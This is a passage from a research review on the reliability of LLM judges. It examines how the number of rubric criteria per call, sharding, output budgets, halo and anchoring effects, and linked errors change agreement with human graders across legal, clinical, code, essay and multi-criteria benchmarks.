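| 64 | 0.819 | 0.634 | 0.488 |
| 128 | 0.839 | 0.639 | 0.615 |

Here the budget per verdict is constant along each row, and kappa falls from left to right in all four rows. With 32 tokens per verdict, for example, it drops from 0.719 to 0.494 as the list grows from 8 to 32 multiplications. A larger budget usually raises kappa, but much less on long lists. With 128 tokens per verdict, the judge scores 0.615 on 32 multiplications, which is lower than its score on 8 with 16 tokens per verdict.

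The researchers summarise the grid with one factor for each load and one for each budget, relative to the mean of about 0.633. The load factors are 1.20, 0.99 and 0.84 for 8, 16 and 32 multiplications. The budget factors are 0.92, 0.96, 1.01 and 1.11, from the smallest budget to the largest. For 8 multiplications with 128 tokens each, the prediction is 0.633 × 1.20 × 1.11 = 0.843, which is 0.004 above the observed 0.839. For 32 multiplications with 64 tokens each, it is 0.633 × 0.84 × 1.01 = 0.537, which is 0.049 too high.

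Together, the factors explain 91% of the variance in the grid, which is less impressive than it sounds because the fit uses six free parameters to describe twelve values. The result also gives little support to multiplying the load and budget effects, since adding them explains about 90% of the variance in the same values.

The grid excludes calls with only four multiplications because surplus budget led the judge to over-reason and raise false alarms. These false alarms conflict with the assumption that g never falls as the budget grows.

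Haiku can evidently check 64 multiplications in one call if it has room and works through them in order. On the same kind of task as in the grid, a full-budget call with the step-by-step instruction scored 1.00 on lists of 8, 16, 32 and 64 multiplications. The ordinary holistic call also scored 1.00 on lists of 8, but only 0.56, 0.58 and 0.51 on the longer lists. The decline along the rows of the grid therefore can't come from a fixed limit on how many verdicts the judge can handle. It shows how Haiku performs when it gets a long list without being told to take the entries one by one.

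The formula could still hold if the instruction raises h, and Akinwande and colleagues lean this way when they describe the instruction as an intervention on attention. But h would then depend on the prompt as well as on the judge and the load, and a better prompt might remove the load effect. They also cite this task as a case where output space is the bottleneck and sharding is unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with using it as the direct test of a separate load term. The case for that term depends more on PaperBench, where the same instruction did not restore Opus's performance at 116 criteria, though with only 69 tokens per criterion.

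### Other explanations

A judge that returns a bare list of verdicts gives each one without written reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses and found that reasoning made them considerably more accurate, especially in subjects that require a lot of it. But when Zhang and colleagues had judges explain a verdict before giving it, afterwards or not at all, explaining afterwards, which is too late to inform the verdict, produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. In the PaperBench experiment, the single-verdict calls use the same yes-or-no format as the holistic ones, so missing reasoning can explain the difference between them only if the judge reasoned in the single-verdict calls. Whether it did is again unknown, because the output was not reported.

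Long inputs also cause errors. Kutomanov describes NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant passage share no wording, so a model can't find the passage by matching words. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores. PaperBench submissions and legal contracts can be longer than that. Every call contains the full evidence, but searching a long text for 116 things may be harder than searching it for one.

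Similar criteria may also interfere with each other. In an experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov also describes, models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value for each label. With the text length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. A judge could likewise find the right passage but apply it to the wrong criterion. In a load sweep, this would look like limited attention, but more reasoning might not fix it, whereas clearer or more distinct criteria might help.

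The judge's earlier verdicts may also influence its later ones, because they are part of the text it works from. Single-verdict calls remove both this influence and the load, while a full-budget call keeps the influence. Comparing the four arms therefore can't separate the effect of earlier verdicts from the effect of load.

### Many instructions or problems at once

Research on other tasks also finds that models do worse when they have more to do at once, but the limits have risen quickly. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68%. The software company Arize repeated the test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), a blog post without peer review, and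 found that they could include all 500. When given 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99%. But including a word doesn't require checking evidence, so a judge built on one of these models won't necessarily handle hundreds of criteria well.

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel. It put several exam problems into one prompt and also varied the output limit. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 82% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when it received them one at a time. It solved an average of 52% when each prompt contained two to five problems. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens barely changed the results. Unlike the PaperBench control, this test gave models that already wrote long chains of reasoning far more room to continue.

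DeepSeek-R1 rarely ran out of space for its output. Its most common failures were reasoning mistakes and skipped problems, often after it had concentrated on the first one. A judge that must fill in a verdict for every criterion can't visibly skip one, but it could fill in a verdict without checking. Some smaller models did run out of space. Endless repetition and cut-off replies made up nearly half of Light-R1-7B's errors. Too many tasks and too little space can both lower accuracy, and which matters more depends on the model.

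Less reasoning per problem doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that raising the number of questions per prompt from one to 15 cut average reasoning from 2,950 tokens to 710, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. One of the two models in that study was also DeepSeek-R1, and the difficulty of the questions may explain the different outcomes. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 lost almost no accuracy on school-level word problems, scoring 96.2% both on single problems and in prompts with three to twelve of them.

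## For which judges and tasks does the number of verdicts not matter?

Some judges return 20, 30 or even 64 verdicts in one call without any clear loss of accuracy. Akinwande and colleagues found this with their stronger judges on clinical trials, two judges on factual claims and one on code patches. Rao and Callison-Burch found it with three inexpensive judges on short texts. For these judges and tasks, splitting a rubric into smaller calls costs more without improving the verdicts, and sometimes seems to make them worse.

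### Clinical trials

ROBoto2, the dataset on risk of bias in clinical trials, uses 22 standard questions from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The questions are about whether a trial's design or conduct could have distorted its result. The answers are rarely in one place in the article. When the experts explained an answer, they cited a single supporting paragraph only 13% of the time and otherwise drew on the whole study.

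Akinwande and colleagues gave each judge the article, typically about 6,000 tokens long, and had it answer "yes", "no" or "no information" to each question. They report results for trials with at least 16 answered questions. These are the kappas:

| Questions per call | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.340 | 0.470 | 0.405 |
| 8 | 0.321 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.467 | 0.403 |
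| 2 | 0.397 | 0.451 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.458 | 0.395 |

Haiku, the weakest judge, gains 0.076 when it answers one question at a time (95% interval 0.033 to 0.117). If chance agreement is about 40%, that is roughly one more correct answer per trial. Groups of two also help, but the results for groups of four and eight are within the noise, so splitting the questions into groups of those sizes would have cost more and achieved little.

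Sonnet and Opus do about as well with all the questions in one call as with any smaller number. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that 22 questions don't exceed the capacity of these judges. That may be right, but a judge can do equally well with any number of questions and still answer poorly. Opus never gets above 0.422, which is hardly better than Haiku's best result and below every figure for Sonnet. It also had room to improve, since a larger budget for a single call helped it more than groups of four did. Something other than the number of questions seems to cause its errors on this task.

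### Factual claims

FActScore contains biographies written by language models and split into single claims, such as a date of birth. Human annotators labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by Wikipedia. Akinwande and colleagues gave Sonnet and Haiku either 10 or 30 claims from one of 40 biographies, along with the person's Wikipedia article.

| Judge | 10 claims, holistic | 10 claims, groups of four | 30 claims, holistic | 30 claims, groups of four |
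|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.620 | 0.638 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.634 | 0.633 |

The researchers describe this as no decline in accuracy, but holistic kappa does fall when the list grows from 10 to 30 claims, by 0.068 for Sonnet and 0.045 for Haiku. The number of verdicts per call can't be the reason, because kappa falls about as much (by 0.069 and 0.044) when the claims are judged four at a time. The longer lists probably contained harder claims.

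The test stops at 30 claims, and Sonnet might have done worse with a list of 100. On PaperBench, its holistic calls fell far behind its calls with groups of four only when there were 64 or more criteria.

### Code patches

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of real software tasks, in which hidden tests determine whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) works. Akinwande and colleagues mixed correct patches with failing ones that models had written. They put 8 to 64 patches in each bundle and had Opus 4.8 score each patch for signs of a defect.

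The measure was AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen defective patch gets a higher defect score than a randomly chosen working patch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Patches in the bundle | One call | Split among four calls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.751 | 0.708 |
| 24 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| 48 | 0.828 | 0.772 |
| 64 | 0.833 | 0.757 |

With one call per bundle, AUC rises from 0.751 to 0.833 as the bundle grows. Splitting the work into four calls seems to do slight harm. The four calls score 0.038 lower with 48 patches and 0.055 lower with 64 than a single call with the larger budget, and both intervals exclude zero.

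These results are too weak to show that Opus reviews code better when it has more of it to review. The researchers tested each bundle size on only eight bundles, and their own rule treats sharding comparisons on fewer than 30 as underpowered. Sharding was also behind in a larger run of 40, where the judge could execute code, but the gap of 0.054 had a standard error of 0.037 and could easily be chance. The results do make a large loss from bundling unlikely, at least for this judge.

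The AUCs are also hard to compare with the kappas from grading, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If Opus became stricter towards every patch as the bundle grew, it would reject more working patches, and kappa could fall while AUC stayed the same. Splitting the bundle into four calls could also lower AUC even if Opus judged each patch equally well, because the scores from all four calls are ranked together and a 0.6 in one call may not mean the same as a 0.6 in another.

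### Do stronger judges tolerate more verdicts?

Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the number of verdicts a judge can handle grows with its capability. The clinical results fit this claim, since only the weakest judge benefited from smaller calls. The legal results seem to fit too, but the PaperBench results don't. The table shows how much sharding raised kappa on the legal tasks, compared with an ordinary holistic call, and on PaperBench, compared with the full-budget control.

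| Judge | Legal, holistic | Legal, groups of four | Legal, gain | PaperBench, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.099 | 0.076 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 0.040 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.655 | 0.043 | 0.142 |

(The legal figures come from a subset with ten responses per task, which all three judges graded. Sonnet's kappas therefore differ slightly from those on the fuller sample.)

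On the legal task, the gain in kappa from sharding shrinks from 0.099 for Haiku, the weakest judge, to 0.043 for Opus, the strongest. This order could be chance, because Haiku's interval (0.014 to 0.205) includes the gains of both other judges. Stronger judges also make fewer errors for sharding to remove. If chance agreement is the same for all three judges, the number of errors is proportional to 1 − kappa. Sharding then removed about 15% of Haiku's errors, 14% of Sonnet's and 11% of Opus's, so the share removed hardly depends on capability.

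On PaperBench, Opus 4.8 gains the most from sharding, although it is the strongest of the four judges. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage at equal budget is "strongest for the most capable judge". Their claim about capacity could still be true, because the gain from sharding is a poor measure of capacity. Sharding can only remove errors that come from having too much to check. Haiku's kappa on PaperBench is only 0.42 even with sharding, so most of its errors have other causes. Opus 4.8 does well on single criteria, so a long list can reduce its accuracy more.

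The load at which a judge's own accuracy starts to fall is a more direct measure of its capacity. On the legal tasks, Sonnet's accuracy began to fall at a smaller load than Opus 4.8's, as the claim predicts. The PaperBench results suggest the opposite. Sonnet's holistic call did no worse than groups of four at 16 criteria, while Opus 4.8's already did worse than its single-verdict calls at 8. Those small sets are noisy, but they don't support the idea that the stronger judge tolerates a longer list.

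So more capable judges may be able to handle more criteria per call on some tasks, but it isn't safe to give a judge more criteria just because it is a better model. All the judges in these experiments are Claude models, and the relationship could differ for other model families.

Smaller calls sometimes make up for a weaker judge. On PaperBench, Sonnet with sharding (0.75) beats Opus 4.6 in an ordinary holistic call (0.68) and matches Opus 4.6 with the full budget. On the legal tasks, Sonnet in groups of four (0.622) scores about the same as Opus 4.8 in holistic calls (0.612). Haiku with sharding doesn't reach Sonnet's holistic score on PaperBench, the legal tasks or the clinical trials.

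### Short texts with short rubrics

Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges from three other companies on work that is probably more common than grading entire code repositories. Their nine human-labelled test sets include chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, essays by English learners, and dialogues. Rubrics averaged between 2 and 10 criteria, depending on the test set.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge received the whole rubric instead of one criterion at a time. A positive figure means the judge was more accurate with the whole rubric.

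| Judge | Change, all nine sets | Change without the learner essays | Cost, one criterion per call | Cost, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Overall, the cheaper whole-rubric calls were no less accurate. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 27 combinations of judge and test set, fell in 11 and stayed the same in three. Without the learner essays, none of the three overall changes is distinguishable from zero.

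On those essays, whole-rubric calls raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. In the main test, only these two changes remained significant after correction for the 27 comparisons. Both judges marked the essays much more severely than the human raters did, which often made them wrong. With one criterion per call, Luna gave the right mark only 14.1% of the time, and its marks averaged 1.28 levels too low on a five-level scale. With the whole rubric, they averaged 1.05 levels too low. The improvement may therefore have come from milder marking rather than closer reading.

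The largest losses from whole-rubric calls were Luna's 5.3 points on answers to open-ended questions and Gemini's 4.5 points on replies from AI assistants. With so many comparisons, Gemini's loss could be due to chance. Luna's is less likely to be, because it stayed significant after correction in one of the two significance tests. A user who looked only at the averages would miss a loss like this.

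Results weren't noticeably worse for longer rubrics, but there is little evidence on the longest ones. On the set with about ten criteria per dialogue, accuracy stayed the same for Luna, fell by 2.6 points for Gemini and rose by 3.0 for DeepSeek. The set contains only 25 dialogues, too few to rule out a loss of several points.

Many individual verdicts changed between the two modes even though accuracy was similar. Luna gave a different verdict for 24.3% of the criteria it judged, DeepSeek for 22.6% and Gemini for 11.6%. Some of this is ordinary randomness. When Rao and Callison-Burch resent a sample of the whole-rubric calls unchanged, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed, as did 12.1% of DeepSeek's and 7.4% of Gemini's. On that sample, switching modes changed more verdicts than resending did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The two modes ran eight days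 apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of this excess. The rest comes from the number of criteria in a call, which corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. These changes make little difference to a benchmark average, but they could matter to a student whose mark changes.

These judges also reasoned before answering and wrote an explanation for every verdict, whereas the holistic PaperBench call returned a bare list under a tight output limit. The extra room to reason may have kept their accuracy from falling, or the short texts and rubrics may have been enough. Because the study compares only two modes, it can't show how many criteria these judges could handle before their accuracy fell.

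### RAND's comparison of grading methods

The success of the single rubric in the RAND report by Dev and colleagues is only weak evidence against sharding. Two of the report's other methods divide the rubric, but only one clearly uses separate calls.

In the list-of-items method, the judge decides on one item per call, and a program adds up the verdicts. Dev and colleagues tried it on 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with 1 to 22 items to check. The figures are average errors in the total score, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

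| Judge | Single rubric | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

Separate calls reduced the error of the three smaller models and slightly increased that of the two larger ones. The confidence intervals overlap for every model, though only barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Similarly, only the weakest judge benefited from separate calls on clinical trials. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with several criteria in one prompt.

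All five models did worse with separate calls on a second task, marking logs of AI agents that tried to order DNA online. GPT-4.1's error, for example, rose from 0.038 to 0.086. The scale ran only from 0 to 6, so a single call presumably caused little overload.

The single-rubric judge returns one overall score rather than a verdict on each item, so its decision load is one however many items it considers. The comparison therefore differs slightly from one between a holistic call and single-verdict calls. The study shows that asking for the total directly can work as well as adding up separate verdicts, but it doesn't show whether a judge could return 22 reliable verdicts in one call.

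The other method, criteria decomposition, has a language model rewrite the rubric as a weighted tree of criteria and subcriteria. Dev and colleagues used six subcriteria for school essays and nine for attempts to make models produce harmful content. Error rose for all five judges on both tasks. GPT-4.1's error barely rose on the essays (0.134 to 0.136) but more than doubled on the harmful content task (0.098 to 0.235).

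The report's methods chapter specifies separate calls for the list of items but not for decomposition. Even if each subcriterion got its own call, decomposition also changes the rubric's wording and fits the weights to synthetic examples, which Dev and colleagues suspect it overfit. Its poor results are a reason to be wary of having a model rewrite an expert's rubric, but they are weak evidence about how many of the original criteria belong in one call.

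### What separates the cases

Neither the number of verdicts nor the length of the evidence explains on its own when accuracy falls. Opus 4.8 scored 64 code patches in one call with no apparent loss of accuracy, but it agreed with lawyers less when it judged 20 criteria in one call than when it judged 4. Haiku did worse when it answered all the questions about the clinical articles together, even though those articles are about a sixth as long as the contracts.

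Akinwande and colleagues mainly attribute the difference between tasks to whether the judge must combine information from across a long document. A judge can check a date of birth against one sentence and read each patch separately, but a legal criterion may depend on clauses many pages apart. This explanation fits most of their results, but they never vary how much of a document a criterion depends on while keeping the judge, the text and the number of criteria the same.

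The difficulty of each check is just as hard to isolate. Akinwande and colleagues describe the FActScore claims as individually easy, yet Sonnet agrees with the human labels less often on them than on PaperBench criteria in small calls. Flawed labels could explain the lower agreement, but the agreement rates still don't show that the claims were easier. The arithmetic experiment is another problem for their explanation, because multiplying two numbers requires no document, and Haiku still did worse on long lists unless the prompt told it to work through them one at a time.

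Multiplications, legal criteria and PaperBench criteria all require several steps of work per verdict. A judge is likely to skip steps when a call requires more work than the judge does before answering, whether or not the evidence is long. Code patches are hard to fit into this explanation, because deciding whether a patch works also takes reasoning. The bundling test covered only Opus 4.8, and a weaker judge might have struggled.

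The number of verdicts is least likely to matter when a judge has room to reason, the text is no more than a few pages and the rubric has ten criteria or fewer. Strong judges can handle more criteria, as with the 22 questions on each clinical trial. But with long contracts, 20 criteria per call were too many even for Opus 4.8.

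## Do verdicts on different criteria influence each other?

Verdicts on different criteria influence each other in most of the judges that researchers have tested. When a judge decides on several criteria in one call, its verdicts agree with each other more often than when each criterion has its own call. The effect on accuracy is less consistent, and one of the stronger judges was slightly more accurate with the criteria together.

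### How an earlier verdict can affect a later one

A judge writes its verdicts in sequence, and each one becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. When the judge of the bus report reaches criterion 5, it has already written four verdicts and four explanations. If most of them are favourable, the judge may be more likely to mark criterion 5 as "met", regardless of the report's figures.

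A general impression of the work, such as that its prose is fluent, can similarly affect verdicts on several criteria, even without an earlier verdict. Judging each criterion in a separate call doesn't prevent this, because every call still contains the whole work.

Some dependence between verdicts is correct. If the bus report doesn't state a cost, it can't name a source for the cost, so a judge that fails the report on criterion 2 should usually fail it on criterion 3 too.

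*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score already in the prompt shifts the next one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave its score from an earlier evaluation. The researchers drew this score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

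Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. In a follow-up with one judge and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect. On a classification task with human labels, seeing a wrong earlier label made the judge switch to that label in about 10% of the cases it had decided correctly.

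These earlier scores came from a supposed previous evaluation, not from other criteria in the same reply. The added lines also included an attempt number, and in the few cases the researchers examined closely, the presence of these lines mattered much more than the value of the score. The judges may have reacted more to being told that the text had failed before than to the score itself. The experiment still shows that a judge can treat an irrelevant earlier decision as evidence.

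### The halo effect

Human raters have a similar problem, called the halo effect, in which one impression of a person or a piece of work tends to make the verdicts on different criteria more alike. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, when he reported that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence, physique and character, correlated more closely than he found plausible.

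Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a very strong link between GPT-4's scores on different criteria. They asked it to score summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Part of this gap may be statistical, because the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

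Stureborg and colleagues then varied where coherence came among the four scores GPT-3.5 Turbo gave. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The model gave four scores every time, so the number of scores can't explain the decline. The decline is small, though, and the researchers give no confidence interval for it.

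A judge can also confuse one criterion with another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, wrote clear definitions of 11 aspects of text quality to reduce confusion from vague wording. They then designed 18 ways of altering a text, each aimed at a particular aspect, and had people check the impact of the alterations. They concluded that the models they tested did confuse the criteria. Asking about fewer criteria per call may not fix this, since a judge could mistake fluency for coherence even when scoring only one criterion.

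### The same criteria in separate and joint calls

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and neither 2024 study establishes how much of the problem comes from asking for the verdicts together. The cleanest test of that is in *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges that can read images. It contains pairs of responses to questions about images, and the judge chooses the better response on each criterion, such as completeness or factual accuracy. The human annotators always considered one criterion at a time. The researchers favoured pairs with conflicts, where each response is better on at least one criterion. Of the 299 open-ended pairs, 206 have a conflict, as do 109 of the 126 pairs on reasoning tasks.

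In one condition, the judge made a separate call for each criterion. In the other, it received all the criteria that applied to a pair in one call and gave a justification and a choice for each. The prompt for the combined call included an instruction not to let one judgement influence another. Both conditions used the same model settings.

The table gives accuracy, averaged over the criteria, and trade-off sensitivity. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflicting pairs in which the judge also prefers different responses on at least two of the conflicting criteria. A judge that always picks the same response on every criterion scores zero. Each cell shows the percentage for separate calls first, then for joint calls.

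| Judge | Accuracy, open-ended | Accuracy, reasoning | Trade-off sensitivity, open-ended | Trade-off sensitivity, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 64.9 | 69.8 → 63.2 | 66.0 → 38.8 | 84.4 → 58.7 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 → 68.8 | 80.9 → 75.6 | 64.6 → 58.7 | 83.5 → 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 → 67.1 | 73.1 → 71.0 | 66.5 → 62.6 | 75.9 → 56.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 62.6 → 60.7 | 78.9 → 82.6 |

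Joint calls lowered trade-off sensitivity in seven of the eight comparisons. The drops were large for GPT-4o on both kinds of task and for Gemini on reasoning. GPT-5 changed by only about four pairs in each direction, which could easily be chance. Accuracy fell for GPT-4o and o4-mini, rose for GPT-5 and moved in both directions for Gemini.

GPT-4o's results on conflicts suggest that its errors became linked when it judged criteria in a joint call. Xiong and colleagues also measured how often a judge gets both sides of a conflict right. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o did so for 44.9% of conflicts with separate calls and 26.4% with joint calls. If its verdicts on the two criteria were independent, these rates would be about 48% and 42% (its accuracies of 0.696 and 0.649, each squared). The result for separate calls is close to this prediction, but the result for joint calls is far below it and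 barely above the 25% expected from coin flips.

Favoring the same response on every criterion can improve some of a judge's scores. On open-ended tasks, judging all criteria in one call raised the share of pairs on which o4-mini got every criterion right from 32.8% to 36.8%, although it resolved fewer conflicts between criteria. In nearly a third of those pairs, the criteria don't conflict, so a judge that prefers the same response throughout can get every criterion right.

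One of o4-mini's replies shows how this can happen. A user had asked for a single ten-year age bracket for a man in a photograph and a description of his hair. Response 1 said "30s" but also mentioned "period attire", which o4-mini considered invented when it judged factual accuracy alone. Response 2 invented nothing but gave an age range spanning two decades. In separate calls, o4-mini agreed with the human annotators, preferring Response 1 for completeness and Response 2 for factual accuracy. In the joint call, it preferred Response 1 for both. Under factual accuracy, it ignored the period attire and criticised Response 2 for the age range, which it had already criticised under completeness.

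Each pair in this experiment had only about 3.3 criteria. A judge that can handle dozens of criteria is unlikely to be overloaded by three or four, so limited attention is a poor explanation for these results. Xiong and colleagues instead attribute them to the way a model's later output depends on its earlier output. The results are also consistent with the judge forming one general impression and applying it to every criterion.

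### Why high correlations prove little on their own

Few studies compare joint and separate calls. More often, researchers have only the scores from joint calls and measure how closely those scores correlate. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. In one reply, the judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria.

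For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation averaged over four judges was above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that five supposedly separate criteria give little more information than a single score would.

But the actual qualities of the answers are also correlated. This test compared models ranging from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M will usually write answers that are less correct, less complete and worse in style, so even a perfect judge would produce high correlations. A stricter test would compare models of similar ability, or answers that people had altered on only one criterion.

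Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so earlier verdicts in the same reply can't be the main reason the criteria rank the models so similarly. Either models that are better on one criterion really do tend to be better on the others, or the scores reflect the same general impression in every call.

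They also tested whether the overall verdict follows from the five criterion scores. They fitted equations that predict the verdict from the scores, some with squared and interaction terms, and measured how much of the variation in the verdict remained unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
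| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The criterion scores explain most of the variation in GPT-4o mini's overall verdicts and hardly any in DeepSeek's without reasoning. Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the judge was instructed to decide how much each criterion matters for each query. The weights should therefore differ between a coding question and a poem, but each equation uses one set of weights for all queries. Unreadable output may also contribute, since in the five main configurations the program failed to extract between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek's scores and recorded "no preference" instead. The figures are a good reason not to assume that an overall verdict summarises the criterion scores beside it, but they don't measure how much one criterion influences another.

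### Residual halo in essay scores

To separate halo from real quality, a researcher must remove the part of the correlation that the work itself explains. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this for 12 LLM judges and 977 practice essays for ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Each judge scored an essay's five competencies from 0 to 200 in a single call and could not add explanations.

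To measure residual halo, a statistical model first predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, so both residuals are +40. If a judge's residuals on different competencies tend to rise and fall together across many essays, something other than the essays' overall quality links them. Residual halo is the average correlation between these residuals.

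The mean residual halo was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The judges' raw correlations were much higher, between 0.48 and 0.79, so treating raw correlation as halo would overstate it. The residual figure still includes more than contamination between verdicts, because a judge that rates an essay higher overall than the other judges do will have positive residuals on all five competencies.

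Human raters also show residual halo. The planned comparison with human scores, which came from different essays and a different rubric, suggested that the judges had more. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score 700 English essays on the same traits as two trained human raters, and fitted one statistical model to all the scores for each essay set. The 7,700 calls work out to one per judge per essay, so each judge again scored all of an essay's traits in one call.

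| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. This check wasn't part of the original plan, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The human figures depend heavily on the method, since the same raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only human scores. The joint model included eleven judges and two humans, so its estimates of essay quality probably reflect mostly the judges' views, which would make the humans' disagreements with the judges look like halo. The results therefore give no good evidence that LLM judges are worse than trained people, but they don't show that the judges are better.

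Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the judges' halo. When six inexpensive judges did this on 125 of the Brazilian essays, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. This test was also exploratory, and Sunkavalli doesn't report whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones. About half the halo remained even though no call contained another competency's score, so some of it must come from a general impression of the essay or from real links between the competencies.

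### What linked errors do to a total score

Opposite mistakes partly cancel out in a rubric score. Linked errors cancel less, since a judge that is too generous on one criterion tends to be too generous on the others. If the errors on K criteria are equally large and every pair has a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent errors:

```
effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)
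```

For example, with 20 criteria and a correlation of 0.26, close to the mean residual halo in the essay scores, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.26) = 20 / 5.94, or about 3.4. The 20 verdicts then give about as much information about the total as 3.4 independent verdicts would. The typical error in the total is about 2.4 (the square root of 5.94) times as large as it would be with independent errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score that would typically be off by 0.10 with independent errors would be off by about 0.24 with linked errors.

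This is not an estimate for any actual rubric, because residual halo measures the correlation between deviations from a statistical model, not between errors against correct verdicts, and the essays were scored in points on five competencies, not marked as met or unmet on 20 criteria. The formula also applies only to the total. Kappa computed on individual verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem, because each verdict could be as accurate as before.

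A longer rubric would barely help. With the same correlation of 0.26, 100 criteria have an effective number of 3.7, and no rubric can exceed 1/0.26, or about 3.8. Reducing the correlation would help more. If separate calls halved it to 0.13, as they roughly halved halo in the essay test, the effective number for 20 criteria would rise to 5.8.

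## Does a verdict depend on the other items in the prompt?

A judge's verdict on a borderline item often depends on which other items are in the prompt and on their order. These effects barely change average accuracy, because the verdicts that become correct largely offset those that become wrong.

The halo effect links verdicts on a single piece of work. Verdicts on separate pieces of work can also influence each other when they are graded as a batch, meaning in one call. A judge that grades a batch of 25 students' answers has read the other 24 and written verdicts on them before it decides on the last one. A student's mark can therefore depend on who else is in the batch.

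### Average accuracy

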